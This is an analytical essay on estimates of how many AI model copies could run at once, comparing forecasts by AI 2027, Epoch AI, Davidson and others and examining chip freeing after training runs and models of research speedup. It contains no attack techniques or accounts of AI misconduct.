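To run as many copies as possible, a company puts the whole model on each chip, where it takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Another 11 TB holds the caches of 440 copies, with an average of 20,000 tokens of text each. The chip reads all 16 TB to write one token for every copy. At 720 TB per second, it can do this 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten copies. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens per second, but the 1,000 chips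 run only 1,000 copies and produce about one-fifteenth as many tokens in total.

The forecasters chose a point between these extremes for each quarter of 2027. In the last quarter, the company has 10,000 of the chips, and better algorithms have shrunk its model to 2 trillion parameters. It runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each. The summary of AI 2027 gives a million copies at 500 words per second each, which is 2.6 times as many tokens in total. The first figure may be an average for the quarter and the second a forecast for the end of the year.

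Neither count takes into account how much arithmetic the chips would have to do. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters needs 4e12 FLOP per token, so the 600,000 copies would use about half of the chips' 8-bit peak and the million copies would use about 130% of it. A million copies could run only if the chips worked at 4 bits and were twice as fast that way. Epoch estimates that real services reach 5% to 30% of the 8-bit peak. At 30%, the company could run about 350,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each. Chips with twice an H100's bandwidth for the same arithmetic should reach a higher share of their peak than today's chips do, but the forecast is right only if that share is much higher.

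By contrast, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate counts arithmetic and allows for memory only through an assumed utilization rate. Epoch AI suggests in a footnote that a more careful estimate could count the bandwidth of a company's whole fleet of chips, as the AI 2027 forecasters tried to do.

### Five methods for counting the first AGIs

The LessWrong post takes its training compute from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which examines whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. Running Epoch's published code gave 1.9e29 FLOP for 2030, when electricity becomes the limit. The post assumes that training lasts 100 days and tries four human speeds, from 1.16 tokens per second for typing to 13.3 for Davidson's 10 words per second.

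**A fixed ratio.** The first method assumes that every future model has the same training-to-inference ratio as GPT-3, about 900 billion tokens. The ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so the method implies that a developer in 2030 trains on only 300 billion tokens. A model would need about 110 quadrillion parameters to use 2e29 FLOP on so little text, and the chips could run only 7,800 copies of it at 13.3 tokens per second. A larger training run would not change the number of copies, because the model would be proportionally larger.

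The writers called this their least appealing method. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and using that model's ratio instead of GPT-3's gives about 860,000 copies. The writers also tried GPT-4 but miscalculated its ratio. They put it at 59.7 billion, or 597 billion if a tenth of the parameters are active, but their inputs give 6 trillion and 60 trillion. The populations they list, 52,000 and 518,000 copies, are correct for those inputs.

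**Constant compute per token.** The second method follows Aschenbrenner. It starts with an estimate of 13 million daily ChatGPT users, doubles it to allow for growth, and assumes 15 requests of 2,000 tokens from each user. This comes to about 9 million tokens per second, or 675,000 copies of GPT-4. Scaling the number of copies in proportion to training compute gives 6.1 billion in 2030.

The method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, which ran on the chips that served customers, but takes its growth rate from training runs. Some of that traffic probably went to models smaller than GPT-4. The method also implies that a 2030 model trained with 9,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 would still need only about 2.7e11 FLOP per token.

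The third method divides the computing power of the same chips by 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, and gives 22 million AGIs in 2030. In a comment, Byrnes preferred 1e14 FLOP/s and would divide the whole world's computing power by it. Epoch estimates that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025, which would give 240 million to 320 million AGIs at peak 8-bit speed. Byrnes does not expect AGI to be a language model, so he sees little reason to count tokens.

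The fourth method starts with an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 generates 256 tokens per second. A training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would produce a model with 100 times the parameters, so each chip would generate 2.56 tokens per second. With 102 million H100-equivalents, a figure based on Epoch's projections, a company could generate 261 million tokens per second, enough for 20 million AGIs.

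This method is the most reliable of the five because it starts from the speed of a real model on a real chip. For the same training compute and run length, the Chinchilla formula gives nearly the same output, 276 million tokens per second. The agreement is partly luck, because this method counts more chips than the training run needs. At 40% utilization, a run of 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days would take about 55 million H100s, a little over half the number this method counts.

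**Capability per token.** The last method corrects the others for models that need more tokens than a person does. The writers define a capability of 0.1 to mean that the AI needs ten times as many tokens, and they give the formula

compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token) = AGI population

Dividing by 0.1 makes the population ten times larger, which is backwards. The formula should multiply by the capability:

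AGI population = compute × capability per token ÷ inference per AGI

The table in the post does reduce the population as capability falls, so the mistake is only in the formula. The post also says the table assumes human reading speed, 5.28 tokens per second, but the flat-cost column uses 13.3.

The 2024 post could only use guesses for capability per token, ranging from 0.1 to 0.00001. METR's tests now allow a rough estimate for software tasks. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, and a person reads about 19,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5's capability per token was between about 0.02 and 0.2. With these values, the chip method at reading speed gives roughly 1 million to 9 million AGIs running at once instead of 50 million.

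The writers also averaged all the estimates from their first four methods and got 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. They then multiplied by 24 to allow for round-the-clock work, several AGI projects and the end of training. These averages mean little because they combine forecasts for different years, and the 2.8 billion figure is dominated by the very large flat-cost estimates for the 2030s. Adding another decade to the table would raise that figure without any new evidence.

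### A gap of 450,000, factor by factor

Some of the disagreement disappears when the estimates are converted to total tokens per second. Four of them, made for different years and models, are then almost the same.

| Estimate | Tokens per second | Tokens per second for each copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, chips of about 2027 | 280 million | 1.7 | 200 million people, after rounding up |
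| LessWrong post, chip method, 2030 | 261 million | 13.3 | 20 million AGIs |
| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027 | 258 million | 430 | 600,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 220 million | 31, averaged over 24 hours | 7 million workers |

The published estimates differ by a factor of more than 300, but the token outputs behind them differ by less than 30%. The analysts mostly disagree about how many tokens to assign to one copy or one person, so comparing the published numbers directly would overstate their disagreement about hardware.

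Larger gaps come from different assumptions about the AI. Davidson's estimate of 3 trillion AGIs is about 450,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers. The table splits this gap of 5.7 powers of ten into three factors. Davidson did not state how much computation each token takes, so the table uses an assumed speed of 10 tokens per second for each of his copies, as in his estimate for GPT-4.

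| Factor | Davidson | Epoch AI | Effect on the gap, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP available in a year | 1e36 | 3.7e27 | +8.4 |
| FLOP per token | 1e15 | 5.3e11 | −3.3 |
| Tokens per day for each copy or worker | 864,000 | 2.7 million | +0.5 |
| Total | | | +5.7 |

The amount of compute accounts for more than eight powers of ten of the difference. Davidson considered a scenario in which AGI is so hard to build that the world has enormous numbers of chips by the time anyone trains it. His copies also use nearly 2,000 times as much compute per token as GPT-5, which offsets more than three of those powers. The conversion from tokens to workers, which explains much of the difference among the four estimates above, contributes only half a power of ten here.

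Part of the difference in FLOP also comes from units. In its account of Davidson's model, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software quality. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so in this example his 1e36 would be 1e35 FLOP on real chips running 2025 software. But each copy would also need a tenth of the compute to run, so the first row would become +7.4, the second would become −2.3, and the total would stay the same. Better software brings AGI sooner, but it changes the number of copies only if it improves inference and training by different amounts.

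The amount of compute needed for human-level AI has the widest range of any input. Davidson and Karnofsky differ by a factor of a million, and nobody can measure it until such a system exists. The next most uncertain input is the number of tokens equivalent to a person's working day, with estimates from 33,000 to 8 million.

Researchers can now measure several inputs that early forecasters had to guess. DeepSeek publishes its models' active parameters and training tokens, so researchers no longer have to infer the compute per token, relative to training compute, from GPT-3 or the Chinchilla rule. SemiAnalysis measures how fast chips run these models, and DeepSeek has published a day's output from its own service. Estimates of companies' chip fleets are less direct, but the 90% ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic extend at most about 45% from the central estimate. For a known open model on known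 chips, the number of copies is now uncertain by well under a factor of ten.

Forecasts share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Karnofsky and Davidson both drew on Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Steinhardt and Epoch AI both use a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes from a study of the clipped phrases people think in. When the same study expanded those phrases into full sentences, the speed rose to about 4,200 words a minute. Using the higher speed would divide any estimate based on the lower one by about eleven. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also suspects that people who forecast when AI will arrive adjust their inputs until the answer seems reasonable.

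### Forecasts that have come due

Davidson predicted in 2023 that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run about 3 million copies of it. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5's training cluster, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. That many chips, running at 10% of their peak 8-bit speed, could run 2 million to 5 million copies of a model with 200 billion active parameters, each generating 10 tokens per second.

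Davidson's estimate was about right because errors in his assumptions roughly cancelled out. He had expected a much larger training run, and a model with at least 16 times as many parameters as Epoch thinks GPT-5 uses for each token. The actual cluster had less computing power than he assumed, but each copy of the smaller model also needed less. By late 2025, OpenAI's chips for serving customers were producing about 220 million tokens per second, enough for 22 million copies. Counting the copies that could run on those chips would make Davidson's figure too low by a factor of seven.

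Aschenbrenner expected AI models to produce a trillion tokens an hour in about 2027, which he equated with the work of 200 million people. The token forecast came true early. OpenAI's models were producing about 0.8 trillion an hour in autumn 2025, and the total reported for Google in July 2025 works out at up to 1.3 trillion. But those tokens did far less work than 200 million people would, since GPT-5 needed at least 17 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as his conversion allows.

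The flat-cost method in the LessWrong post implied about 104 million tokens per second for OpenAI in 2025, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. The post's figure for the largest training run of 2025, 2.4e26 FLOP, was also about half the compute used to train Grok 4.

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to write at five times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second. Services on Nvidia's B200 chips were already running V4-Pro at 50 tokens per second in 2026. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 1e28 FLOP in 2027, three years earlier than he forecast.

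AI 2027 was close on the leading company's computing power. It forecast an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million that autumn. It forecast 4 million for 2026. If OpenAI's 1.74 million at the end of 2025 grew fourfold during 2026, the average for the year would be about 3.8 million.

The forecast was less accurate on training runs. The forecasters expected a run of 1e27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4, to finish in May 2025, and a run of 4e27 FLOP, eight times the size of Grok 4, to finish in February 2026. Larger runs than Grok 4 may have happened without a published estimate. But the forecasters also assumed that 40% of the company's compute would go to training runs, while OpenAI's final runs for released models took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024.

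## Does a finished training run free enough chips for a sudden jump in AI labor?

How soon the copies would appear is a separate question from how many could run. Karnofsky, Amodei and others expect them soon after training ends, because the chips needed to run them are already in place. The argument has four steps.

1. A company finishes training a new model.
2. The chips that trained it become free.
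3. The company copies the model onto those chips.
4. Within days, a huge amount of AI labor of a new quality exists where there was none.

If every step in this argument is correct, a company could go from having no copies of a new AI model at work to having millions in less time than it takes to hire one person.

### Whether the chips are really free

Amodei assumes that a company can use its training resources to run copies. A reader of Karnofsky's essay questioned this, asking whether the supercomputer is "just sitting there" after training, so that running the model costs nothing extra, or whether the company rents its servers and has to pay for them again. A company that rents might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies.

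Karnofsky answered that he meant the looser claim that a developer with twice the resources needed to train the model can also run a huge number of copies. He conceded that training the first such model might use up all of its developer's resources. But he expected investors who had backed a speculative project to provide at least as much money again once it had worked. He also thought that as computing gets cheaper, some company would soon be able to pay for both training the model and running the copies.

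This version of the claim doesn't require idle chips, but the copies can run only once there is money to pay for them. The discussion also considered a developer that spends 99% of its budget on training. With the Cold Takes post's inputs, the remaining 1% would still pay for about 3 million copies for a year.

Money for running copies seems easy to find in 2026. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year that computing capacity cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, which matches a year's rent for H100s at $2 an hour. He put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. The reference run's 160,000 H100s use about 230 megawatts, so at that rate they would bring in about $11.6 billion a year and cost at most $3.5 billion. The revenue estimate is probably too high for H100s, which produce fewer tokens per watt than newer chips, but the margin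 is wide. Patel also said OpenAI had lost money serving GPT-4 on chips of the H100's generation.

The same margin lets a company pay for the next training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run that starts six months later needs about 2.2 times as much compute. To finish in the same number of days, it would need the whole freed cluster, which would supply less than half the necessary chips. The company also needs chips for experiments, and at OpenAI in 2024 final runs took only about a tenth of research spending.

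A commenter on Karnofsky's claim raised the possibility that an AI that has to keep learning while it works might need a large share of its training compute all the time, so the cluster would never be free. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post discussed below, thought that updating a model would take far less. Each copy would send any unusually difficult example, a few kilobytes of text, to a central group of a few thousand GPUs, which would train on the examples and send an updated model back to every copy. If the group had 4,000 GPUs, it would be 2.5% of the reference cluster. The commenter was extrapolating from the way companies already train one model across many thousands of processors, which is a more orderly job than learning from millions of unrelated tasks.

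### How much the freed chips would add

Suppose the whole cluster does go over to running copies. For a company that already runs older models for customers, the increase depends on two shares of its fleet:

increase in serving capacity = share of chips freed ÷ share of chips already serving customers

By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the reference run's cluster is about 9% of OpenAI's fleet, and about half of the fleet serves customers. Using the cluster to serve customers after the run would therefore increase serving capacity by about 18%. If OpenAI stopped all its research and used those chips to serve customers too, its serving capacity would roughly double.

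| Company and what it frees | Share already serving customers | Share freed | Increase in serving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, the reference cluster | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, all research chips | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Anthropic at the end of 2025, the reference cluster | at most 34% | 13% | about 40% or more |
| SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, the reference cluster | 50% (assumed) | 26% | 52% |
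| OpenAI in mid-2024, the GPT-4.5 cluster | about 26% | 20% to 50% | 75% to 190% |

The rows for Anthropic and for GPT-4.5 use spending as a stand-in for chips. Anthropic's split covers the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's in the last row covers all of 2024. These rough estimates suggest that a freed cluster mattered more in 2024, when OpenAI used a much smaller share of its chips to serve customers.

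These increases are modest compared with the growth of AI companies' total computing power. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a company doubles its capacity in six months and adds 18% in about six weeks, so the end of a training run is like getting a few weeks of ordinary growth at once.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post by devrandom, uses the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. If each GPU could write 2,000 tokens per second, as devrandom assumes for an H100, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each. Writing 2,000 tokens per second uses about 14% of an H100's peak 8-bit computing speed, well within the range that real services reach. The cluster must also have enough memory for the copies.

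One commenter objected that the chips would run out of memory long before they ran out of processing power. In the commenter's example, a model has 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's KV cache, which stores results from the text it has already processed, takes up 1% as much space as the model. A million copies would then need about 10 million GPUs. Another commenter replied that in practice, chips generate text only 3 to 10 times more slowly than they read it. The first answered that this gap is an average over many requests, including short ones that need almost no cache, so it is a poor guide to agents with long histories.

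The objection is right about long histories, but the example is extreme. One percent of 100 trillion parameters, at one byte each, is 1 TB per copy, enough for DeepSeek's V3 to store a history of well over 10 million tokens. For models like today's, memory reduces the number of copies with long histories, both on the freed chips and on those already serving customers.

### Putting the new model on every chip

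Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, described a different route to a sudden change, through better software, in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He pointed out that a company that designs a better chip has to wait months for the first ones, and its old chips don't improve, whereas better software can make every chip it already uses more productive at once. He also expected that the compute behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be enough to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

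On this view, the freed cluster would run only a small share of the copies. If OpenAI finished the reference model and replaced its older models with it everywhere, the 870,000 chips that serve customers could run 45 million copies at 10 tokens per second. The freed cluster would add 8 million, or about 16% of the total.

Replacing a model does not add 45 million workers, though, because the chips were already running copies of the old one. The number of copies could even fall. If the old model had 200 billion active parameters and the new one had 1 trillion, the same 870,000 chips would run 9 million copies instead of 45 million. Even with the freed training cluster, the company would have fewer than 11 million copies, although each would be better.

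A company would probably not make the switch all at once. Shulman expected very large models to handle the hardest tasks and call on smaller ones for easy work that doesn't justify the expense of a large model. Customers happy with the older model would keep using it, and the new one would take over only where its extra ability was worth the extra cost.

Copying the weights is the quickest part of switching chips from training a model to running it. Sending a trillion parameters at one byte each takes less than two minutes over a 10 GB per second link. Getting high throughput from the chips takes longer. On B200s, DeepSeek's V4-Pro produced only about 60% as much output at its release as it did a few weeks later, after the software had improved.

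### Work that no earlier model could do

Percentages of serving capacity are the wrong measure if the new model can do something no earlier model could do at any price. If the new model is the first AI that can run a research project from start to finish, the amount of AI labor on such projects rises from zero the day before to whatever the company's chips can support. In the middle case used earlier, the 870,000 chips serving customers would match about 15 million workers, and the freed cluster would add about 2.8 million more.

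Shulman used self-driving cars to illustrate how AI ability can rise for years with little effect and then matter a great deal. A car that has 10 or 100 times as many accidents as a human driver is almost worthless, because insuring it would cost more than the driver's wages. Cutting accidents from 100 times the human rate to 10 times would therefore not help a taxi company, but a car that matched the human rate could replace every driver.

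He agreed that many tasks in AI research might work the same way. The more a project depends on a few steps that only people can do, the more of the benefit comes only when AI can do those steps too. But he expected this to matter less over time, as AI systems learned to work independently and fix their own mistakes. He thought they would speed up research well before they could do all of it.

The size of the jump then depends on how much new work each model can do. Astral Codex Ten reports Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. If a leading company released a new model every three months, it would release about 12 in that time. If progress were even, each would open up less than 7% of the economy's work. That would still be an enormous amount of labor to add in a few days, but far from the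 whole workforce, and people would have seen several smaller jumps before it.

Davidson thought an AI that can do all jobs would most likely take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one that can do 20% of them, but that the figure could be anywhere from 10 times to a billion times. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and training methods have been getting about three times more efficient each year, so effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 3.4 years, while a 10-fold increase takes about 10 months. If the gap were only 10-fold, a company could cross it in one unusually large run.

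Davidson's report responds in part to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI and thinks a sudden jump of this kind is likely. Its best-known argument is that many kinds of apes led roughly similar lives until humans appeared, and humans went on to build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon. A new kind of AI might likewise be far more capable than anything before it, and forecasts based on steady growth in compute would then be of little use.

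Shulman reads the evidence from evolution differently, citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose neuron counts suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no special design. He says that humans also had longer childhoods and more to learn from the people around them, and that these advantages reinforced one another.

But his account also contains a threshold. Small, isolated groups, such as the people of Tasmania, lost skills faster than they invented them, while larger groups gained more than they lost. A small change in how fast people learned or forgot could therefore decide whether a group stagnated or built a civilization. If AI agents made slightly fewer mistakes and caught slightly more of them, the effect on their ability to keep a long project on track might be similarly large. Gradual progress in training makes a sudden jump in useful labor less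 likely, but not impossible.

### Many weaker AIs first

In 2023, a researcher at Open Philanthropy argued more directly against a sudden jump, saying that large numbers of AIs that are mediocre, or good only at particular things, will change the world before any AI is better than human experts at everything.

The argument for a sudden jump is that the world can run a lot of AI labor soon after training ends. A company that trains a very large model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. A small training run uses only a small part of the world's chips, and the company can rent others to run copies.

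To find a minimum, the researcher estimated that all the world's GPUs and Google's AI chips together could do about 4e21 FLOP/s. He assumed that people would want to use a quarter of this, 1e21 FLOP/s, to run an AI of roughly human level. A model trained on that quarter for a year under the Chinchilla rule would have about 11 trillion parameters. If running it takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, which allows for chips working at half their peak speed, the same chips could write about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. The calculation probably counts too many chips, since many have too little memory for such a large model. However, the world had three to four times as much computing power by the end of 2025, which would raise the minimum to more than 40 million tokens per second.

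Weak AIs would matter first because they could produce so many tokens for each human researcher. In the example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Davidson supposes that 20,000 skilled people work on AI software. At 23 million tokens per second, AI could produce more than 1,000 tokens for every second that each of them works. If a token were worth one second of a researcher's thought, AI would do over a thousand times as much work as all the human researchers. It would match them once a token was worth about a thousandth of a second of thought.

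AI would therefore overtake human researchers while each token was still worth far less than a second of human thought. It would compensate by thinking for a long time, splitting work into small pieces, or producing many solutions and choosing the best. When a model as good as a top researcher arrived, it would add to a huge supply of AI labor that was already doing most of the work.

The argument depends on the assumption, which the researcher stated in a footnote, that quantity or speed can make up for a lack of ability. If they can't, people would do nearly all AI research until a model was good enough to do it, and AI labor would then suddenly jump far past human labor.

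Whether more copies can make up for less ability seems to depend on the task. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, small models beat larger ones on tasks that required only one right answer among many attempts. But when Bai and colleagues tested agents on real software problems, using more tokens helped little. Many weak copies can probably replace one strong copy where a computer can test the answer. Deciding which research question to pursue is harder to test, so a better model could bring a more sudden change there.

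A later review of the argument questioned whether the period of many mediocre AIs would ever arrive in the form the researcher described, because companies can now make one reasoning model more capable by using more compute on each problem. The researcher replied that a long chain of ordinary steps is still a large amount of mediocre thinking, even if the user sees one clever answer. If so, the first systems to match experts could be as scarce as in Greenblatt's illustration of 20,000 workers, and a company's serving chips would support very little of the new labor at first.

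The researcher also doubted that AI would improve equally fast at every task. It may become much better than people at some tasks while remaining poor at others, and companies would then automate one task at a time. Each new model could cause a sudden jump in AI labor for a few kinds of work, with other kinds following months or years later.

### Where spare chips went in 2026

Epoch AI found that chip supply was tight and rental prices were rising in 2026, which suggests that finished training runs did not leave the leading companies with large numbers of unused chips.

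Anthropic needed to run many more copies of its models as its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By May, that figure was reportedly approaching $45 billion. In April it signed agreements for computing power with Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. It then agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on computing in all of 2025, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion covered only the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, each would cost about $5.70 an hour, nearly three times the $2 assumed in the reference run.

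About two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on computing went to training, research and its own use of Claude, so it had chips it could have used. The company apparently preferred to pay a rival a high price rather than take chips from research. Some of those chips were running copies of Claude for Anthropic's staff, so moving them would have replaced one use of AI labor with another.

SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to a competitor instead of filling it with copies of its own models. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 made up more than half of the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents in SpaceX's two main data centers. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google. SpaceX was not giving up on training, since it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Still, chips that a developer no longer needs can end up running another company's existing model,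 which increases the quantity of AI labor without changing its quality.

This evidence shows only that companies value their research chips highly when the alternative is serving more customers with models like those already on the market. A model that could do a researcher's job might change that, because its owner would gain by running copies on chips that had sat idle while people thought of experiments, though the experiments would still need chips.

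OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August 2026 is a partial test, because a pause can free chips without producing a new model. The company could use the chips to run more copies of its existing models. If the paused work had taken the same share of the fleet as the reference run, customers could have received about 18% more tokens until training resumed. Higher usage limits or lower prices during the pause would be a sign that OpenAI had moved the chips quickly. Such a pause can't show what happens when a new quality of labor appears, because a company that stops training out of worry about a model would be unlikely to run the unfinished model at scale.

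### When the jump would be large

Serving capacity grows most when a company has used most of its chips on one training run and few on customers. A company that put 80% of its fleet into a run and used 10% to serve older models would have nine times as much serving capacity when the run finished. A secret project might fit this description because it would have few or no outside customers. Outsiders would not have seen the model's weaker predecessors, so the change would seem sudden to them even if it had been gradual inside the project.

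Shulman thought that AI research might push companies toward very large projects. If twice as much compute lets a community of AI researchers work twice as fast, one project with all the chips is worth more than two with half each, so companies would have a reason to combine. He expected such a project to get a large fraction of the world's compute. This fits Karnofsky's concession that the first transformative model might use all of its developer's resources. A run of that size could also produce a large jump in ability, because earlier models would have used much less compute.

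But the number of copies would grow more slowly than the size of the run. Suppose a company has 7 million H100-equivalents and trains a model on 80% of them for 90 days. That cluster is 35 times the size of the reference run's. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would be about six times larger than the dense reference model, so the freed chips could run only about six times as many copies.

A long halt in training new models could cause a similar jump without a giant training run. If companies stopped training for a year while their chip fleets continued to quadruple annually, the next model could run on four times as many chips as before the halt. Those chips would probably run older models in the meantime, so the extra labor would come from replacing those models with the new one.

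Limits on a finished model have the same effect. Karnofsky considered a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power, and quoted Shulman's description of it: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Anyone in that world who obtained the model and could rent chips could run many copies. A company that first gives a new model to a few customers keeps the number of copies small in the early weeks, which gives people time to find the model's faults. But if the limits last a year while chips accumulate, more copies can start the day the company lifts the limits or a rival releases an equally good model without them.

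## What many copies would add to AI research

A company with millions of copies would probably put many of them to work on AI research, because better software would let the same chips run more copies. Davidson argued on Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that these new researchers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

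The factor of 100,000 fits the 30 million copies of GPT-6 he expected if the lab employs about 300 people. With 3,000 researchers and the middle estimate of 2.8 million workers for the reference run's cluster, the factor is about 900. The research speedup would still depend on how much the extra researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### How research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that an AI can do every task in AI research and that the supply of chips has stopped growing. Progress can then come only from software, including training methods, model design, data and the tools around a model. They guess that the extra AI researchers would at first cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

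Research speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. In a toy example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop the process at some point.

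Eth and Davidson describe both cases with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each software doubling needs 2^(1 ÷ r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 ÷ r) ÷ 2

Doublings get faster if r is greater than 1 and slower if it is less than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

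| r | Days for each of the next four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74, 100 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Progress accelerates |

With r at 0.7, progress would be slowing down, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems improve at roughly that rate today from better software and more chips combined.

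To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4 for AI software, after adding gains that these studies miss. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because the labs in the historical data had a growing supply of chips as well as more researchers. They put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

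### Diminishing returns to parallel work

A lab that hires ten times as many researchers does not get ten times as much done. People duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and run out of good ideas to try at the same moment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in an equation for the speed of software progress:

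speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the software, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much a lab loses by doing research in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as much effort makes progress ten times faster.

The effect of Davidson's 100,000-fold workforce depends heavily on λ, which Whitfill and Wu do not estimate. Progress would be about 3,200 times faster with λ at 0.7, 320 times at 0.5 and 32 times at 0.3. Eth and Davidson's guess about the initial speedup corresponds to a low λ, about 0.26 if a workforce a thousand times larger made software progress six times faster.

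These figures assume that cognitive labor is the only input to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs, such as equipment, the remaining 0.3, because labor accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs stay the same, 100,000 times as much cognitive labor multiplies research effort by about 3,200. With λ at 0.5, progress would then be only 56 times faster.

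Copies of an AI may lose less efficiency by working in parallel than people do. Eth and Davidson point out that an AI could develop a research plan and then duplicate itself, so that every copy starts with the same understanding of the project. Copies could also share databases more fully than people can share memories.

But copies that think alike also make the same mistakes. Suppose a lab asks N copies which of two model designs will work better and follows the majority. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, the group is about as reliable as this number of independent judges:

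effective number of judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × c)

If the correlation between copies is only 0.01, a million copies are about as good as 100 independent judges, and adding more copies hardly helps. The correlation between copies of a frontier model is not known. A lab could reduce it by giving copies different information or by using several models. Correlation also matters less when each copy does a separate piece of work, such as testing a different part of a program.

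### Experiments need the same chips

Copies can propose experiments, but running them also takes chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments, not ideas, limit AI research. On this view, a lab should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers, because each copy takes chips away from experiments.

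Whether that is right depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a standard formula from economics:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute used for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on experiments. The key quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between K and L. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab with many researchers can do well with few experiments, for example by designing them better. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the lab. When σ is 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions.

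The table is for a lab with 3,000 human researchers and 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the lab used those chips only to run copies, the copies could do the work of about 15 million workers on the middle estimate. The table assumes that each of these workers is as good as one of the lab's researchers and that researchers and experiments have equal weight. It shows research effort as a multiple of the lab's effort with no copies.

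| Share of research chips running copies | AI researchers | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 0.9 | 1.8 | 21 | 170 |
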